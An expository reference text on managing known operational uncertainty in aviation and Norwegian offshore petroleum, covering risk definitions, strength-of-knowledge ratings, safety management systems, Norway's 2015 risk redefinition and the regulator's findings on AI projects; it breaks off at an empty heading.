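# How high-hazard industries manage known operational uncertainty, and what their methods offer for learning systems

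## Risk, uncertainty and the parts of a safety management system

Offshore petroleum, nuclear power and aviation are high-hazard industries because a failure in any of them can lead to a major accident, such as an explosion, core melt or air crash, that can kill many people or do great damage at once. The people who run these operations never know completely how a system, its users or its surroundings will behave in use. This incomplete knowledge is called operational uncertainty, and often someone on site can say exactly what is uncertain. Suppose an airline's ground crew load aircraft from a truck whose distance sensor should stop it short of the fuselage. The crew have noticed that the sensor misreads in fog, so on foggy mornings they drive slowly and one of them walks ahead. The airline's written procedures don't mention fog. No manager is responsible for finding out how bad the misreadings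 are, and a new driver will hear of them only if a colleague happens to mention them.

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, calls this kind of hazard an "unknown known" in his chapter of Motet and Bieder's *The Illusion of Risk Control* (2017), because some people know of it but the people analysing the risk do not. In his example from the petroleum industry, the results of a safety analysis of a critical maintenance job depended on an assumption that others had already questioned elsewhere, and the analysis team had not heard of their doubts. A more serious case is Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's 2018 memorandum, *Integrated and unified risk management in the petroleum industry*, recalled the US Chemical Safety Board's findings that crews on the rig had several times been slow to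 detect kicks (inflows of fluid into the well), once just over a month before the explosion, and that no improvement followed.

### Two definitions of risk

The older definition of risk combines probability with consequence. Aven traces it to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, who in 1711 defined the risk of losing a sum as the sum multiplied by the probability of losing it. Many engineers still multiply probability by consequence.

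Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the multiplication. A one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death both come to 0.001 expected deaths, yet they call for very different preparations. Kaplan and Garrick therefore kept the parts separate. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

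R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The analyst can rank the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to get the probability of at least a given amount of damage. For example, the loading truck might have a yearly probability of 0.01 of scraping an aircraft's paint, 0.002 of denting its skin and 0.0001 of damaging its structure. The yearly probability of a dent or worse would then be 0.0021, and that of any damage would be 0.0121. These sums, plotted against damage, form a "risk curve".

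Critics of early nuclear risk studies had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a category for everything the analysts had not thought of, to which they must also assign a probability. The fog would fall into that category on an analyst's list, although any member of the loading crew could have named it as a specific scenario.

Under the newer definition, risk is the consequences of an activity and the uncertainties about them. Probability is one way to describe that uncertainty and is no longer part of the definition. The Society for Risk Analysis glossary (2018) includes a description of risk that fits this definition, (C′, Q, K). C′ is the consequences the analyst chooses to specify, Q is a measure of uncertainty about them (usually a probability), and K is the background knowledge on which both are based, including a judgement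 of how strong that knowledge is. Norway's petroleum regulator adopted a definition of this kind in 2015.

The glossary's committee printed older and newer definitions side by side because it thought agreement on a single set unrealistic. Aven led that committee and is also the main advocate of the newer definition, so the glossary and his own work are not independent sources. The newer definition is also not a sharp break with the past, since Kaplan and Garrick had already written that risk is "uncertainty + damage". Aven counts this as an early version of the newer definition, though one for which they developed no theory. A careful analyst could always have described the knowledge behind a probability, but under the newer definition a description of risk is incomplete without it.

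### Variation and ignorance

Any such description involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from natural variation, and more data helps describe it but does not remove it. From thirty years of weather records, the airline could learn how the number of foggy mornings varies from one November to another, but it still could not know exactly how many there will be next November. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence can reduce it. For example, if the airline does not know how the sensor behaves in fog, a few weeks of tests might largely settle the question.

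Variation and incomplete knowledge usually occur together. Engineers who design an offshore platform need to know how high the waves will be, but wave heights vary, and the engineers may be wrong about how they vary. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway notes that engineers need a lot of data from the location to predict wave heights, as well as good models, theories and assumptions.

In another chapter of Motet and Bieder's book, Ove Njå, Øivind Solberg and Geir Sverre Braut dispute that evidence reduces uncertainty about the future. They argue that better data narrows only the uncertainty in methods and measurements. Their disagreement is about what uncertainty is, and it gives the airline no reason to skip the fog tests, since the airline has to act on its estimate either way.

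Kaplan and Garrick made a related distinction between frequency, which is the outcome of repeated trials, and probability, which is a degree of confidence. They linked the two using the example of a lottery basket holding coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence that someone about to draw a coupon blindfolded would have that its number will be 632 or lower. This definition lets an analyst state a probability for an event that has never happened, but readers cannot tell from the number alone whether it came from long experience or a guess.

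### Same probability, different strength of knowledge

Strength of knowledge is a judgement of how good the data, models and assumptions behind a risk estimate are. Suppose the airline estimates the probability that a truck's brakes will fail on an approach to an aircraft, and the probability that its sensor will misread. It estimates both at 0.001, the first from 20 failures in 20,000 approaches in all weathers, and the second from one misreading in 1,000 approaches, all in clear air.

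One difference is that the sensor estimate rests on less data, so it is less precise. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0006 to 0.0015 for the brakes and from about 0.00003 to 0.0056 for the sensor. The highest plausible value for the sensor is more than 200 times the lowest.

The interval also misses the larger problem, which is the assumption that clear-air tests represent all weathers. If 5% of approaches take place in fog, and the sensor misreads in one foggy approach out of ten, the true probability is

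0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

or six times the estimate. Another 20,000 approaches in clear air would shrink the interval neatly around the wrong number. Aven, in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, writes probabilities as P(A | K), the probability of event A given knowledge K, to keep this dependence in view. One of his slides shows a probability below one in ten million that is conditional on a single assumption.

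Analysts can let the strength of knowledge affect the decision as well as the description. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway summarises a rule from the industry association Norwegian Oil and Gas, under which a risk meets an acceptance criterion if its probability is within the limit and the knowledge is strong, or if its probability is well within the limit and the knowledge is not weak. With a limit of 0.002, the brakes pass because even the top of their interval is below it. The sensor fails because nobody has tested the condition that matters most, even though its estimate is half the limit.

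That summary of the rule gives no numbers for "strong", "weak" or "big margin", and the people who grade the knowledge may also be the ones who want the approval. The rule does at least require someone to write down a grade, which a colleague can challenge.

### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's documented policies, risk controls, performance checks and training for managing safety. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets international standards for these systems in an annex it amended in 2025. The US version, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, 2015), divides an SMS into four parts.

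- **Safety policy** sets the objectives and the responsibilities. An "accountable executive", who controls the money and staff for the operation, must sign it, and the airline must identify which levels of management may accept a risk.
- **Safety risk management** is the process of describing a system, identifying its hazards, and analysing, assessing and controlling the risk.
- **Safety assurance** is the collection and analysis of data to find out whether the controls work and whether new hazards have appeared.
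- **Safety promotion** covers training and communication.

The FAA's *Safety Management System*, a guidance page from the US aviation regulator, shows risk management and assurance as a loop. Accepted risks go into routine monitoring, and any new hazards or ineffective controls it reveals go back into risk management.

Suppose one of the loading crew reports the fog problem. The policy obliges employees to report hazards, and the airline must run a confidential system, as part of assurance, that lets them do so without fear of reprisal. Once a report identifies a hazard, the airline must apply risk management to it. Analysts describe the truck's purpose, its operating environment, the loading procedure, the people and equipment involved, and the interfaces with other systems. They judge how severe and how likely a collision would be, and find the risk unacceptable under the airline's own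 process. As a control, they propose that when visibility falls below 400 metres, a second person should guide the truck on foot and the driver should disregard the display. Before introducing the control, they must evaluate whether it will make the risk acceptable. If the truck's manufacturer contributes to the safety of the airline's service and could fix the sensor, the airline must also notify the manufacturer of the hazard.

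Promotion comes next, because drivers need to know what has changed and why. Some months later, the airline checks the control as part of its safety assessment. If the observers find that on half of the foggy mornings the shift was too short of staff to spare a guide, the control is ineffective and the airline returns to risk management. The airline must keep its record of the original analysis as long as the control remains relevant, and the results of its checks for at least five years.

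Part 5 defines risk in the older way, as the "composite of predicted severity and likelihood" of a hazard's potential effect. It does not require airlines to record how strong the knowledge behind a likelihood is. An analyst who never spoke to the crew could enter a likelihood of 0.001 for the sensor, find the risk acceptable, and comply with every step.

### A working test for formal treatment

An organisation can therefore have a complete SMS that does not address a particular uncertainty, even one well known to the people who work with it. To compare cases from different industries, this reference uses its own working test, which does not come from any regulation or standard. A known uncertainty has received *formal treatment* if it has a written owner, a criterion, a required action and a review.

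| Element | What must exist in writing | Fog before the report | Fog after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person or post responsible for the uncertainty | Nobody | Manager of ground equipment |
| Criterion | A condition that triggers action | Each driver's own sense of "too foggy" | Visibility below 400 metres |
| Required action | What people must then do | A habit among experienced crew | A guide on foot; the driver disregards the display |
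| Review | A date or event that reopens the question | None | After three months, and after any change to the sensor |

The elements depend on one another. An instruction to "take care in fog" has no criterion or definite action, so no auditor could find that a driver had broken it. A control without a review can stay in force long after an airline has replaced the sensor that made it necessary.

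None of the four requires a good probability estimate. The airline can set a visibility limit before it knows how often the sensor fails, then test the sensor to find out whether the limit is right. Norwegian petroleum regulation has a similar cautionary principle, under which a company facing serious or uncertain consequences should reduce the risk and the uncertainty, or not go ahead.

The test can establish that a treatment exists, but not that it is effective. A limit of 400 metres may be wrong, and a named owner may do nothing. The test is useful because its four elements leave evidence in documents, so an outsider can look for them at an oil company or a software developer.

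### Systems that learn, and evidence that goes out of date

All of this becomes harder when a system's behaviour comes from training on data. Suppose the airline replaces the truck's sensor with a camera and a neural network, a program that estimates distance from images using a very large number of values adjusted during training. The network's behaviour in fog depends largely on the images it was trained with, rather than on a rule written by an engineer, so engineers cannot predict that behaviour simply by reading the code.

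The supplier of such a learned system can manage it in three ways. It can freeze the network at release, so that the trucks run the tested version until someone deliberately replaces it. It can retrain the network from time to time on new images and release each result as a new version. Or it can let the network keep learning on the truck with every approach, so that the network in use in the evening may differ from the one used that morning.

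Test results from before a network is retrained may not hold afterwards, a problem that seldom arises when a mechanic replaces a worn brake pad with an identical one. Training can change any of the network's values, so a version that handles fog better may handle low sun worse. To show with 95% confidence that a network misreads in fewer than one foggy approach in 1,000, the airline needs about 3,000 foggy approaches without a misreading, provided that the approaches are independent and equally risky. If the supplier sends a new version every month and the trucks make 100 foggy approaches a month, no version collects more than 100. Even if all 100 are free of misreadings, they show with the same confidence only that the network misreads in fewer than about 3% of foggy approaches.

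The supplier can recover part of the lost evidence by running stored images of fog through each new version. But this does not test how the truck will behave as a whole, because on a moving truck each estimate affects the driving, which affects what the camera sees next. A network that learns in use is even harder to test because it has no fixed version. The airline would have to rely on limits to how far the network may change, continuous checks, and a simpler device that can stop the truck.

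Freezing the network avoids this problem but does not stop its surroundings from changing. The airport may install new floodlights, or airlines may repaint their aircraft in colours that were rare in the training images. Changes in the data or surroundings after training are called drift when they make a learned system less reliable. Drift has no number or date to mark it, as a new version does, so the airline will notice it only if somebody keeps comparing the network's estimates with measured distances.

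Two of Part 5's general duties apply here, although it contains nothing specific to learned systems. An airline must apply risk management when it revises an existing system, and it must monitor its operational environment for changes. The first duty leaves open how large a change counts as a revision. If the airline counts every monthly retraining, it must repeat the analysis twelve times a year. If it counts none, by December it will be operating its trucks based on evidence about a network that the supplier withdrew in January.

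## Norway's 2015 redefinition of risk and what changed in practice

US aviation rules still define risk by severity and likelihood. Norway's petroleum regulator used a similar definition until the end of 2014, when its guidance to companies described risk as "a combination of probability and consequence". Since 1 January 2015, the guidance has defined risk as "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty". *Implementing an uncertainty-based risk conceptualisation in the context of environmental risk assessment* (2019), a paper on oil spill analysis, gives both definitions. The regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (Petroleumstilsynet), is now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil).

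The definition is in the guidance to section 11 of the Framework Regulations, which covers risk reduction. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *§ 11 Risk reduction principles*, "consequences" includes conditions and incidents that could lead to harm, as well as the harm itself. A corroding gas pipe is therefore a consequence of running a platform, and so is the leak it might cause. The uncertainty is about which incidents can happen, how often, and how much damage they will do. An engineer who knows that the pipe is corroding, but not how fast, can describe this as a risk before anyone has estimated a probability.

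### Why the regulator changed the definition

The regulator's inspectors had been finding the same faults in companies' risk assessments for years. Petroleumstilsynet's *Risikobegrepet i petroleumsvirksomheten* (2016), a memorandum on the new definition, lists them. Some assessments read like copied text and contained little about the operation in question. Others came so late that changing the design had become difficult and expensive. Some analysts argued that there was no reason to spend money on reducing a risk because its probability was low and it was well within the company's acceptance criterion. Some claimed to have assessed the risk of a major accident when they had looked only at the failure of a few barriers, the measures that prevent an accident or limit its harm. Some companies used risk analyses to justify decisions they had already made.

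The memorandum illustrates the trouble with bare probabilities through a bet. A stranger in the street offers you one throw of a die. If it shows anything from one to five, you win 6,000 kroner, and if it shows a six, you pay 24,000. Your chance of winning is 5/6, and a little more arithmetic gives your average gain:

(5/6 × 6,000) − (1/6 × 24,000) = 1,000 kroner

You should play, based on those figures. But they depend on the die being fair, the stranger's money being real, and nobody waiting to steal your wallet. If the die is loaded so that a six comes up one time in three, the average gain of 1,000 kroner becomes an average loss of 4,000.

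The regulator considered probabilities useful in many cases and did not want companies to give them up. It objected to "mechanical" calculation that hid the uncertainties, and it thought some uncertainties were too large for a probability to help anyone decide. In its view, major accident calculations always produce a low probability, very serious consequences and almost unlimited uncertainty, and everyone knows this before the analysis starts.

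Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Clarification of the risk concept* describes the new wording as a restatement that imposed no new requirements and agreed with ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. Legally, this seems right. Section 11 already required a company that knows too little about the effects of a technical, operational or organisational solution to choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. This requirement predates the 2015 definition, because the section's text has not changed since 2011.

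Companies still wanted to know what they should do differently. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Aerial perspective on risk*, an article in the regulator's journal, Bodil Sophia Krohn asked what the change meant "in purely practical terms". Krohn was head of risk management at the industry association Norwegian Oil and Gas, which had made a film to explain the new thinking. In the film, a hiker wonders whether to step onto Kjeragbolten, a boulder wedged in a crevasse about 1,000 metres above sea level. An expert says nobody has ever fallen off and puts the risk at 0.000000001 per cent. The hiker replies that the expert knows nothing about the wind or the state of the hiker's shoes.

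The expert's figure is also far more precise than his evidence allows. By the same arithmetic as for the foggy approaches, 3,000 people stepping onto the boulder without a fall would rule out only a risk above about one in 1,000. That limit is 100 million times his estimate.

The regulator answered the practical question with more guidance. Petroleumstilsynet's *Notater om risikostyring* (2016), a set of slides, announced two memoranda on risk, neither legally binding. Within the industry, Norwegian Oil and Gas' *Enhanced risk assessment and management* (2015) reported on a working group that had reviewed the companies' risk analyses, starting from the new definition.

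### What people in the industry noticed

Several years later, researchers asked people in the industry what had changed. Much of this work came from RISKY, a project that NTNU Social Research in Trondheim ran from 2021 to 2024. The Research Council of Norway's *Consequences of fundamental changes in risk regulation* records a grant of 11.9 million kroner and a plan to study documents and interview people, mainly in the Norwegian petroleum sector.

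For *An uncertain risk concept?* (2023), Standal, Holen and colleagues interviewed 12 risk professionals from four oil and gas companies as part of RISKY. Ten had at least 20 years' experience. A contact person in each company supplied names and forwarded the invitations, so the researchers do not know how many people declined or how they differed from those who accepted. The participants also knew the interviews were about the new definition.

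Some of the 12 participants thought that probability and consequence already dealt with uncertainty, for example through confidence intervals, and one dismissed the subject as an academic issue. Others treated uncertainty as a third factor. One engineer described a risk matrix (a grid of probability against consequence) in which users also record how sure they are of where they have placed the risk. Most of the 12 went further and saw uncertainty in everything underlying the analysis, including its methods, historical data and, above all, assumptions. One participant remarked that what counts as uncertain depends on who is in the room.

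Most of the participants reported little change in their methods. An engineer with more than ten years in technical safety was now more aware that the answers were inexact, but used the same tools as before. Where quantitative analyses had changed, analysts had mainly added a written description of the uncertainties and assumptions. A risk manager recalled having to search through a document for the assumptions, which people now stated more openly. The manager could not tell whether the new definition had caused this or the field had simply matured.

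The clearest gain was that analysts felt better able to discuss uncertainty with their managers, because they could cite the regulator's definition and so avoid seeming vague or indecisive. This could matter a good deal in a company where managers expect a single number. But Standal and colleagues did not establish whether managers made different decisions as a result, and they called for research on this.

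Two other studies from the same year found somewhat more change. *Redefinition of Risk in Norwegian Petroleum* (2023) is based on interviews with seven operational decision-makers, who reported greater awareness of uncertainty and the adoption of new tools and assessments, though they wanted better ones. For *Risk in transit* (2023), Haavik, Kongsvik and Vigen interviewed oil company employees and consultants, and also found greater awareness, along with "some direct effects on risk analysis tools". Haavik and Vigen had also worked on the study by Standal and colleagues, so the different findings do not come from rival research teams.

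Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a new tool. A manager who starts to receive matrices with a field for uncertainty may well see a new tool, while the engineer who fills them in may see the old matrix with an extra field. The groups' jobs also differed, and consultants may have seen the methods of several companies.

Samples of this size are good for finding out which views exist. If one in five risk professionals held a certain view, a random sample of 12 would include at least one of them with probability

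1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93

and a random sample of seven with probability 0.79. They are poor for finding out how common a view is. A majority of 12 may be only seven people, and seven out of 12 is compatible with anything from about 28% to 85% of the profession. Even these figures flatter the study, because company contacts picked the candidates and may have favoured colleagues with an interest in the subject. A stronger test would compare the companies' risk analyses from before and after 2015.

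Røyksund and Engen (2020), in *Making sense of a new risk concept in the Norwegian petroleum regulations*, found that the regulator had supported the new definition in order to challenge existing practice. According to Standal and colleagues, they also suggested that methods may have changed little because the definition was closer to what practitioners already did. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the faults the inspectors had listed, unless analysts already understood the uncertainty and the people who used their results did not.

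The second explanation is that NORSOK Z-013, the industry's main standard for risk analysis, kept the old definition until 2024. The regulations refer to this standard as one way to meet their requirements, so when these studies appeared in 2023, an analyst could still follow an approved method that defined risk by probability and severity. The 2008 edition of NS 5814, Norway's general standard for risk assessment, had also defined risk by probability and consequence, but the 2021 edition defined it by uncertainty about whether an unwanted event will happen and what its consequences will be.

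### Rating the knowledge and the assumptions

Risk researchers had been developing methods that could turn the definition into routine work. The simplest is to put a strength-of-knowledge rating next to each probability. In the notation of the previous section, where a risk description is (C′, Q, K), the measure of uncertainty Q then has two parts:

Q = (P, SoK)

P is the probability and SoK is the strength-of-knowledge rating. Several rating schemes exist, and *Implementing an uncertainty-based risk conceptualisation in the context of environmental risk assessment* mentions one that Flage and Aven proposed in 2009. The criteria now in NORSOK Z-013 include how reliable the data are, how far experts agree, how accurate the models are, and how much the assumptions simplify. A company might rate its knowledge as strong only if that knowledge does well on all four criteria, and as weak if it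 does badly on any of them.

Analysts cannot tell what to fix from a single rating for a whole analysis, so they also need a list of its assumptions. Older guidance dealt with doubtful assumptions by making them pessimistic. For example, the industry's 2007 guideline for oil spill analysis advised using cautious values where exact knowledge was missing, but included no way to judge how biased or uncertain those values were.

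Flage and Berner published a method in 2018 that ranks assumptions by how critical they are. The analyst judges how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong, how likely it is to be wrong, and how strong the knowledge behind it is. An assumption that hardly affects the result can be left alone even if nobody knows much about it. One whose failure could push the risk over the limit needs attention if it is likely to be wrong, or if the analyst has little basis for believing it is right. The ranking matters because a large analysis contains many assumptions, and a company that tried to follow up all of them would probably do so poorly.

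### The same cell, a different action

Suppose that a platform's crane lifts containers over a gas pipe with a protective cover. If a container falls and ruptures the pipe, several people could die. The company estimates the frequency of such an accident as follows:

200 lifts a year × 0.00002 drops per lift × 0.1 ruptures per drop = 0.0004 ruptures a year

In the company's risk matrix, this belongs in the cell for "several deaths" and "0.0001 to 0.001 a year". The company's limit is 0.001 a year, so under the older definition the analysis could end there and the lifts would continue.

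Now the analyst lists the three assumptions and works out what would happen if each of them were wrong.

| Assumption | Evidence | Plausible error | Ruptures a year if wrong | Strength of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lifts a year pass over the pipe | The crane's log | 250 lifts | 0.0005 | Strong |
| One lift in 50,000 ends in a drop | Records for the same type of crane on many platforms | One in 40,000 | 0.0005 | Strong |
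| One drop in ten ruptures the pipe | A computer model of lighter containers | One in two | 0.002 | Weak |

The estimated number of lifts and rate of drops could both be wrong without bringing the risk near the limit. But a plausible error in the assumption about the cover would put the risk at twice the limit, and the company has never tested the cover with the containers it now uses.

The lifts fail the industry association's rule for acceptance criteria, from Norsk olje og gass' *Sorte svaner* (2017), because the company's knowledge is weak, and under the rule that is enough to fail however low the estimate. The company therefore bans lifts over the pipe while it contains gas, and makes the technical safety manager responsible for having the cover tested. In the tests, four drops out of 40 rupture the pipe, matching the estimate of one in ten. Even the top of the 95% interval, about 24%,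 gives a yearly frequency of 0.00095, just inside the limit. The company now rates its knowledge as strong and resumes the lifts. It also requires the manager to stop them and reopen the analysis if anyone wants to lift a container heavier than those in the tests.

The estimate stayed at 0.0004 and the risk stayed in the same cell of the matrix, but the required action changed twice. In its 2016 memorandum, Petroleumstilsynet suggested improving the ordinary matrix by colouring each entry according to how uncertain it is. In this example, the entry would have changed colour after the tests. To stop the lifts, the company also needed a rule that attached an action to the weak rating, and a manager with the authority to carry it out.

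### The 2024 revision of NORSOK Z-013

*Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap* (Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund, 2025) compares the standard's 2024 and 2010 versions. The 2024 version uses the regulator's definition of risk, defines uncertainty for the first time, and treats probability as one way to express it. More importantly for practice, it requires analysts to assess how critical their assumptions are and proposes Flage and Berner's method for doing so. The 2010 version already required analysts to document their assumptions and test how sensitive the results were to them. The 2024 version adds the probability that an assumption is wrong and the strength of the knowledge behind it.

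The first stage of an analysis, when a group of specialists lists the hazards, also includes strength-of-knowledge ratings. The company must keep the results in a separate report and update it throughout the facility's life, because new knowledge may show that a hazard the designers dismissed as negligible needs further analysis. Under the working test, these updates count as a review of the uncertainty.

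The revised standard no longer uses the risk matrix to present results and puts less emphasis on acceptance criteria. The regulator had doubts about those criteria too, and had commissioned a report, *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), to help it decide whether companies should give them less weight, adjust them or drop them.

Another change was meant to save time. A traditional quantitative analysis often started from scratch, even for a well-known design, and could arrive too late to influence it. For familiar designs, analysts may now use simplified methods and conclude, for example, that the explosion risk is no higher than on similar platforms already in operation. They may do this only if the design meets a written set of conditions, called a "validity envelope". For one method of estimating explosion loads, the conditions include natural ventilation,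 natural gas only, and a maximum size for the area. Most advice about uncertainty lacks such a clear criterion for when a method applies. However, the comparison carries over any error in the earlier analyses, and Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues note that there is very little scientific guidance on how to make such comparisons.

They found other gaps in the standard. It defines probability so broadly that an analyst could mean either a long-run frequency or a degree of belief, and it gives no guidance on telling readers which is meant. It also doesn't clearly explain what a "major accident hazard" is, although the whole process starts from a list of them. They still concluded that the revision was a significant step towards current risk science.

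They judged the standard against guidance from the Society for Risk Analysis, whose glossary committee Aven led, and all three work at his university. Their conclusion therefore means that the standard has moved closer to this school of thought. It does not show that platforms have become safer. They also acknowledged that they used the standard as a proxy for practice, and that companies may follow it to varying degrees.

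### Goal-based rules and the missing action

The 2015 definition on its own named no owner and set no criterion, action or review, the four elements of formal treatment. Section 11 did set an action, requiring a company that knows too little to choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty, but it gave no criterion for deciding when a company knows too little. Judging by the interviews, the definition made it easier for analysts to talk about uncertainty but changed their methods only slightly. A widely used standard then took nine years to reflect the change. A definition can probably change practice, but mostly by prompting other people to write the methods and rules that go with it.

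The regulator chose not to write those rules itself in 2015 because Norway's petroleum regulations are largely goal-based. As Petroleumstilsynet's *Notat om risikostyring* (2018) sums up this approach, the authorities decide what the industry must achieve, and the industry decides how. The argument for it is that each company knows its own wells, equipment and weather better than a regulator can. A company in harsher conditions has to do more to reach the same goal, whereas under a fixed list of equipment every company would have to meet the same requirements. Companies can also adopt better technology without waiting for the rules to change. A commission appointed by the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs concluded in 2013 that the system worked well and should stay, although companies needed to get better at managing the risk of major accidents.

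Uncertainty adds the argument that if the regulator required a "strong" rating for approval, companies might produce ratings as mechanically as they did the old probability calculations.

Despite this freedom, a company must meet the minimum safety level whatever the cost, and it cannot use a risk calculation to avoid a specific requirement, such as fire walls between the main areas of a platform.

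Goal-based rules make inspection harder, however. Haavik and colleagues found that companies understood uncertainty in different ways, which made it harder for the regulator to audit them in a structured way. *When Is a Risk Assessment Deficient According to an Uncertainty‐Based Risk Perspective?* (Røyksund and Flage, 2019) points out that the regulator does record "deficient risk assessment" as a breach in its audit reports. But an inspector who calls an assessment deficient has to be able to explain what a sufficient one would have contained.

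The regulator's example of a subsea isolation valve illustrates the difficulty. Such a valve sits on a pipeline near the platform and can cut off the oil and gas that would otherwise feed a fire. The lack of these valves was one reason the 1988 fire on the British platform Piper Alpha was so serious. The Norwegian regulations do not specifically require them, and some projects have gone ahead without them, generally because accidents of this kind are rare and the valves are expensive.

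In 2018, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway proposed a way to decide such cases. A company should adopt a safety measure if it is cheap or if its cost is not significantly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. If the measure meets neither condition, the company should still consider it when there are other reasons for it, such as substantial uncertainty. The regulator noted that companies did not always give these other reasons the same emphasis. But the proposal only requires companies to "consider" the measure, and it does not define "substantial". An inspector can check whether a company weighed the uncertainty before leaving out the valve, but has no written threshold for telling the company that its decision was wrong.

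## Artificial intelligence in Norwegian offshore petroleum

Norway's goal-based offshore regulations contain no separate requirements for artificial intelligence (AI). A company that wants to use a learned system to help drill a well must therefore work out for itself how to show the system is safe enough. Under the 2015 definition of risk, it must also account for what it does not know about the technology.

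Havtil, the regulator, has followed the industry's digital projects since 2018. Three of its specialists, Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), judged that most AI development projects did not adequately identify, assess or reduce the safety risks. They drew on audits, meetings with oil companies and suppliers, conferences, and studies that Havtil had commissioned. Havtil chooses its audits according to risk, so its staff probably see more troubled projects than a random sample would contain. The paper also gives no number of projects, only words such as "many" and "sometimes". It is good evidence that certain problems exist, but not of how common they are.

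### From maintenance advice to automated drilling

Most of the AI systems that Lootz and colleagues describe give advice. They predict when equipment will need maintenance, recognise corrosion in images, help engineers plan wells, and suggest ways to raise production or save energy. The oil company Equinor uses AI to monitor more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026).

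Other systems control equipment while people supervise, as in automated drilling. Few systems work without supervision, although some robots inspect underwater equipment on their own.

Bad advice from an AI system can also cause an accident. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a review by the assurance company DNV for Havtil, gives the example of a maintenance model that wrongly predicts a part will last another year, so nobody replaces it. Torleif Husebø, who has a key role in Havtil's work on AI, distinguishes systems that affect safety indirectly, such as decision support, from those directly connected to it, such as emergency shutdown. In Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective*, he warned that software that optimises drilling is only a small step from software with a safety-critical effect.

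### What Havtil found in the projects

Many of the managers and experts Havtil met were building AI for an industry they did not know. Their knowledge of major accidents varied greatly, and Havtil found no development team that required risk assessment skills or planned to familiarise its members with offshore work. This matters early in a project, because a developer who does not know how a blowout begins is unlikely to collect the data a model needs to recognise one.

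Havtil found that some developers and managers did not know that the regulations require companies to qualify new technology, which means showing by agreed criteria and tests that it meets its requirements under its conditions of use. It also found little contact between developers and the companies' own safety specialists, who could have told them about this requirement.

Project teams consulted users to some extent, but sometimes late, and mainly about normal operation and less about how the system would perform after a failure or during an accident. They often left out safety delegates, who represent employees on safety matters, even when the new system would change how people worked. The risk assessments tended to cover one system and one user, although a driller's cabin may contain several people and a lot of equipment.

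Suppliers of purchased systems did not always tell the buyer what digital solution a product used, or when they had changed it. Some did not document the data or the model version, and it was sometimes unclear whether the supplier or the buyer would maintain the system. A buyer with a written rule to repeat its tests after every change may never repeat them, because it does not know that the model has changed.

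### Relying on a person to step in

Developers, managers and salespeople often told Havtil that their systems would be safe because a person would always be there to detect an error and intervene. Research on automation gives reasons to doubt this. People who only watch a process gradually lose track of its state, and Markussen and colleagues describe them as "out of the loop". They become less alert, assume the system is probably right, and get less practice at doing the task. Better automation can make this worse. An operator who has seen a system succeed 10,000 times has little reason to suspect it the next time and little practice at taking over.

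A model may also give no warning in a situation that was absent from its training data, so the operator has to notice errors from pressures, flows and other measurements. Small deviations are hard to spot. Markussen and colleagues conclude that understanding the process deeply is in most cases more useful for this than understanding the AI, which suggests that a company should be slow to replace experienced drillers with people trained mainly to use the software.

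Even an operator who notices the problem needs time to respond. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that people in a crisis can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. A trained driller may respond much faster to a familiar alarm, but a company that counts on a response within two minutes should test whether its drillers can respond that quickly. Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react contributed to two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

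The assumption of human intervention would therefore probably come near the top of Flage and Berner's ranking, but Havtil found that projects rarely assessed it.

### Why no reports is bad news

The Norwegian petroleum industry has learned much of what it knows about safety from incidents. Companies report gas leaks, well control problems and near misses. Both the companies and Havtil investigate the serious ones, and researchers look for patterns across the investigations. One study traced some leaks to poor displays and controls in process plants. Havtil used such studies to press companies for improvements. Lootz and colleagues credit this learning with part of the long-term fall in major accident risk.

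Nobody has set criteria for reporting incidents that involve AI. As of 2025, Havtil had received no such reports and had seen no systematic reporting within the companies. Lootz and colleagues knew of no investigation of an AI incident in the petroleum industry in any country.

A lack of reports would be reassuring if people knew what to report. Suppose that AI contributed to 20 incidents in a year, and that each had a 1% chance of somebody recognising its role and reporting it. The probability of receiving no reports would be

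0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If there had been no incidents, the probability of receiving no reports would be 1. So the absence of reports hardly helps Havtil tell a year with no incidents from a year with 20.

The companies would still report a serious gas leak, but an investigator who does not ask whether a model had recommended postponing the maintenance may blame a worn seal and stop there. Near misses are even easier to miss. If a driller ignores a model's bad advice and nothing happens, the driller has to tell someone for the company to learn that its model can be wrong.

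A criterion for reporting AI errors is missing. A company could, for example, require a report whenever someone acted on a wrong result from an AI system, or would have done so without a second check. This would produce many trivial reports at first, but the company could raise the threshold once it knew which reports were useful.

### The 2025 letter

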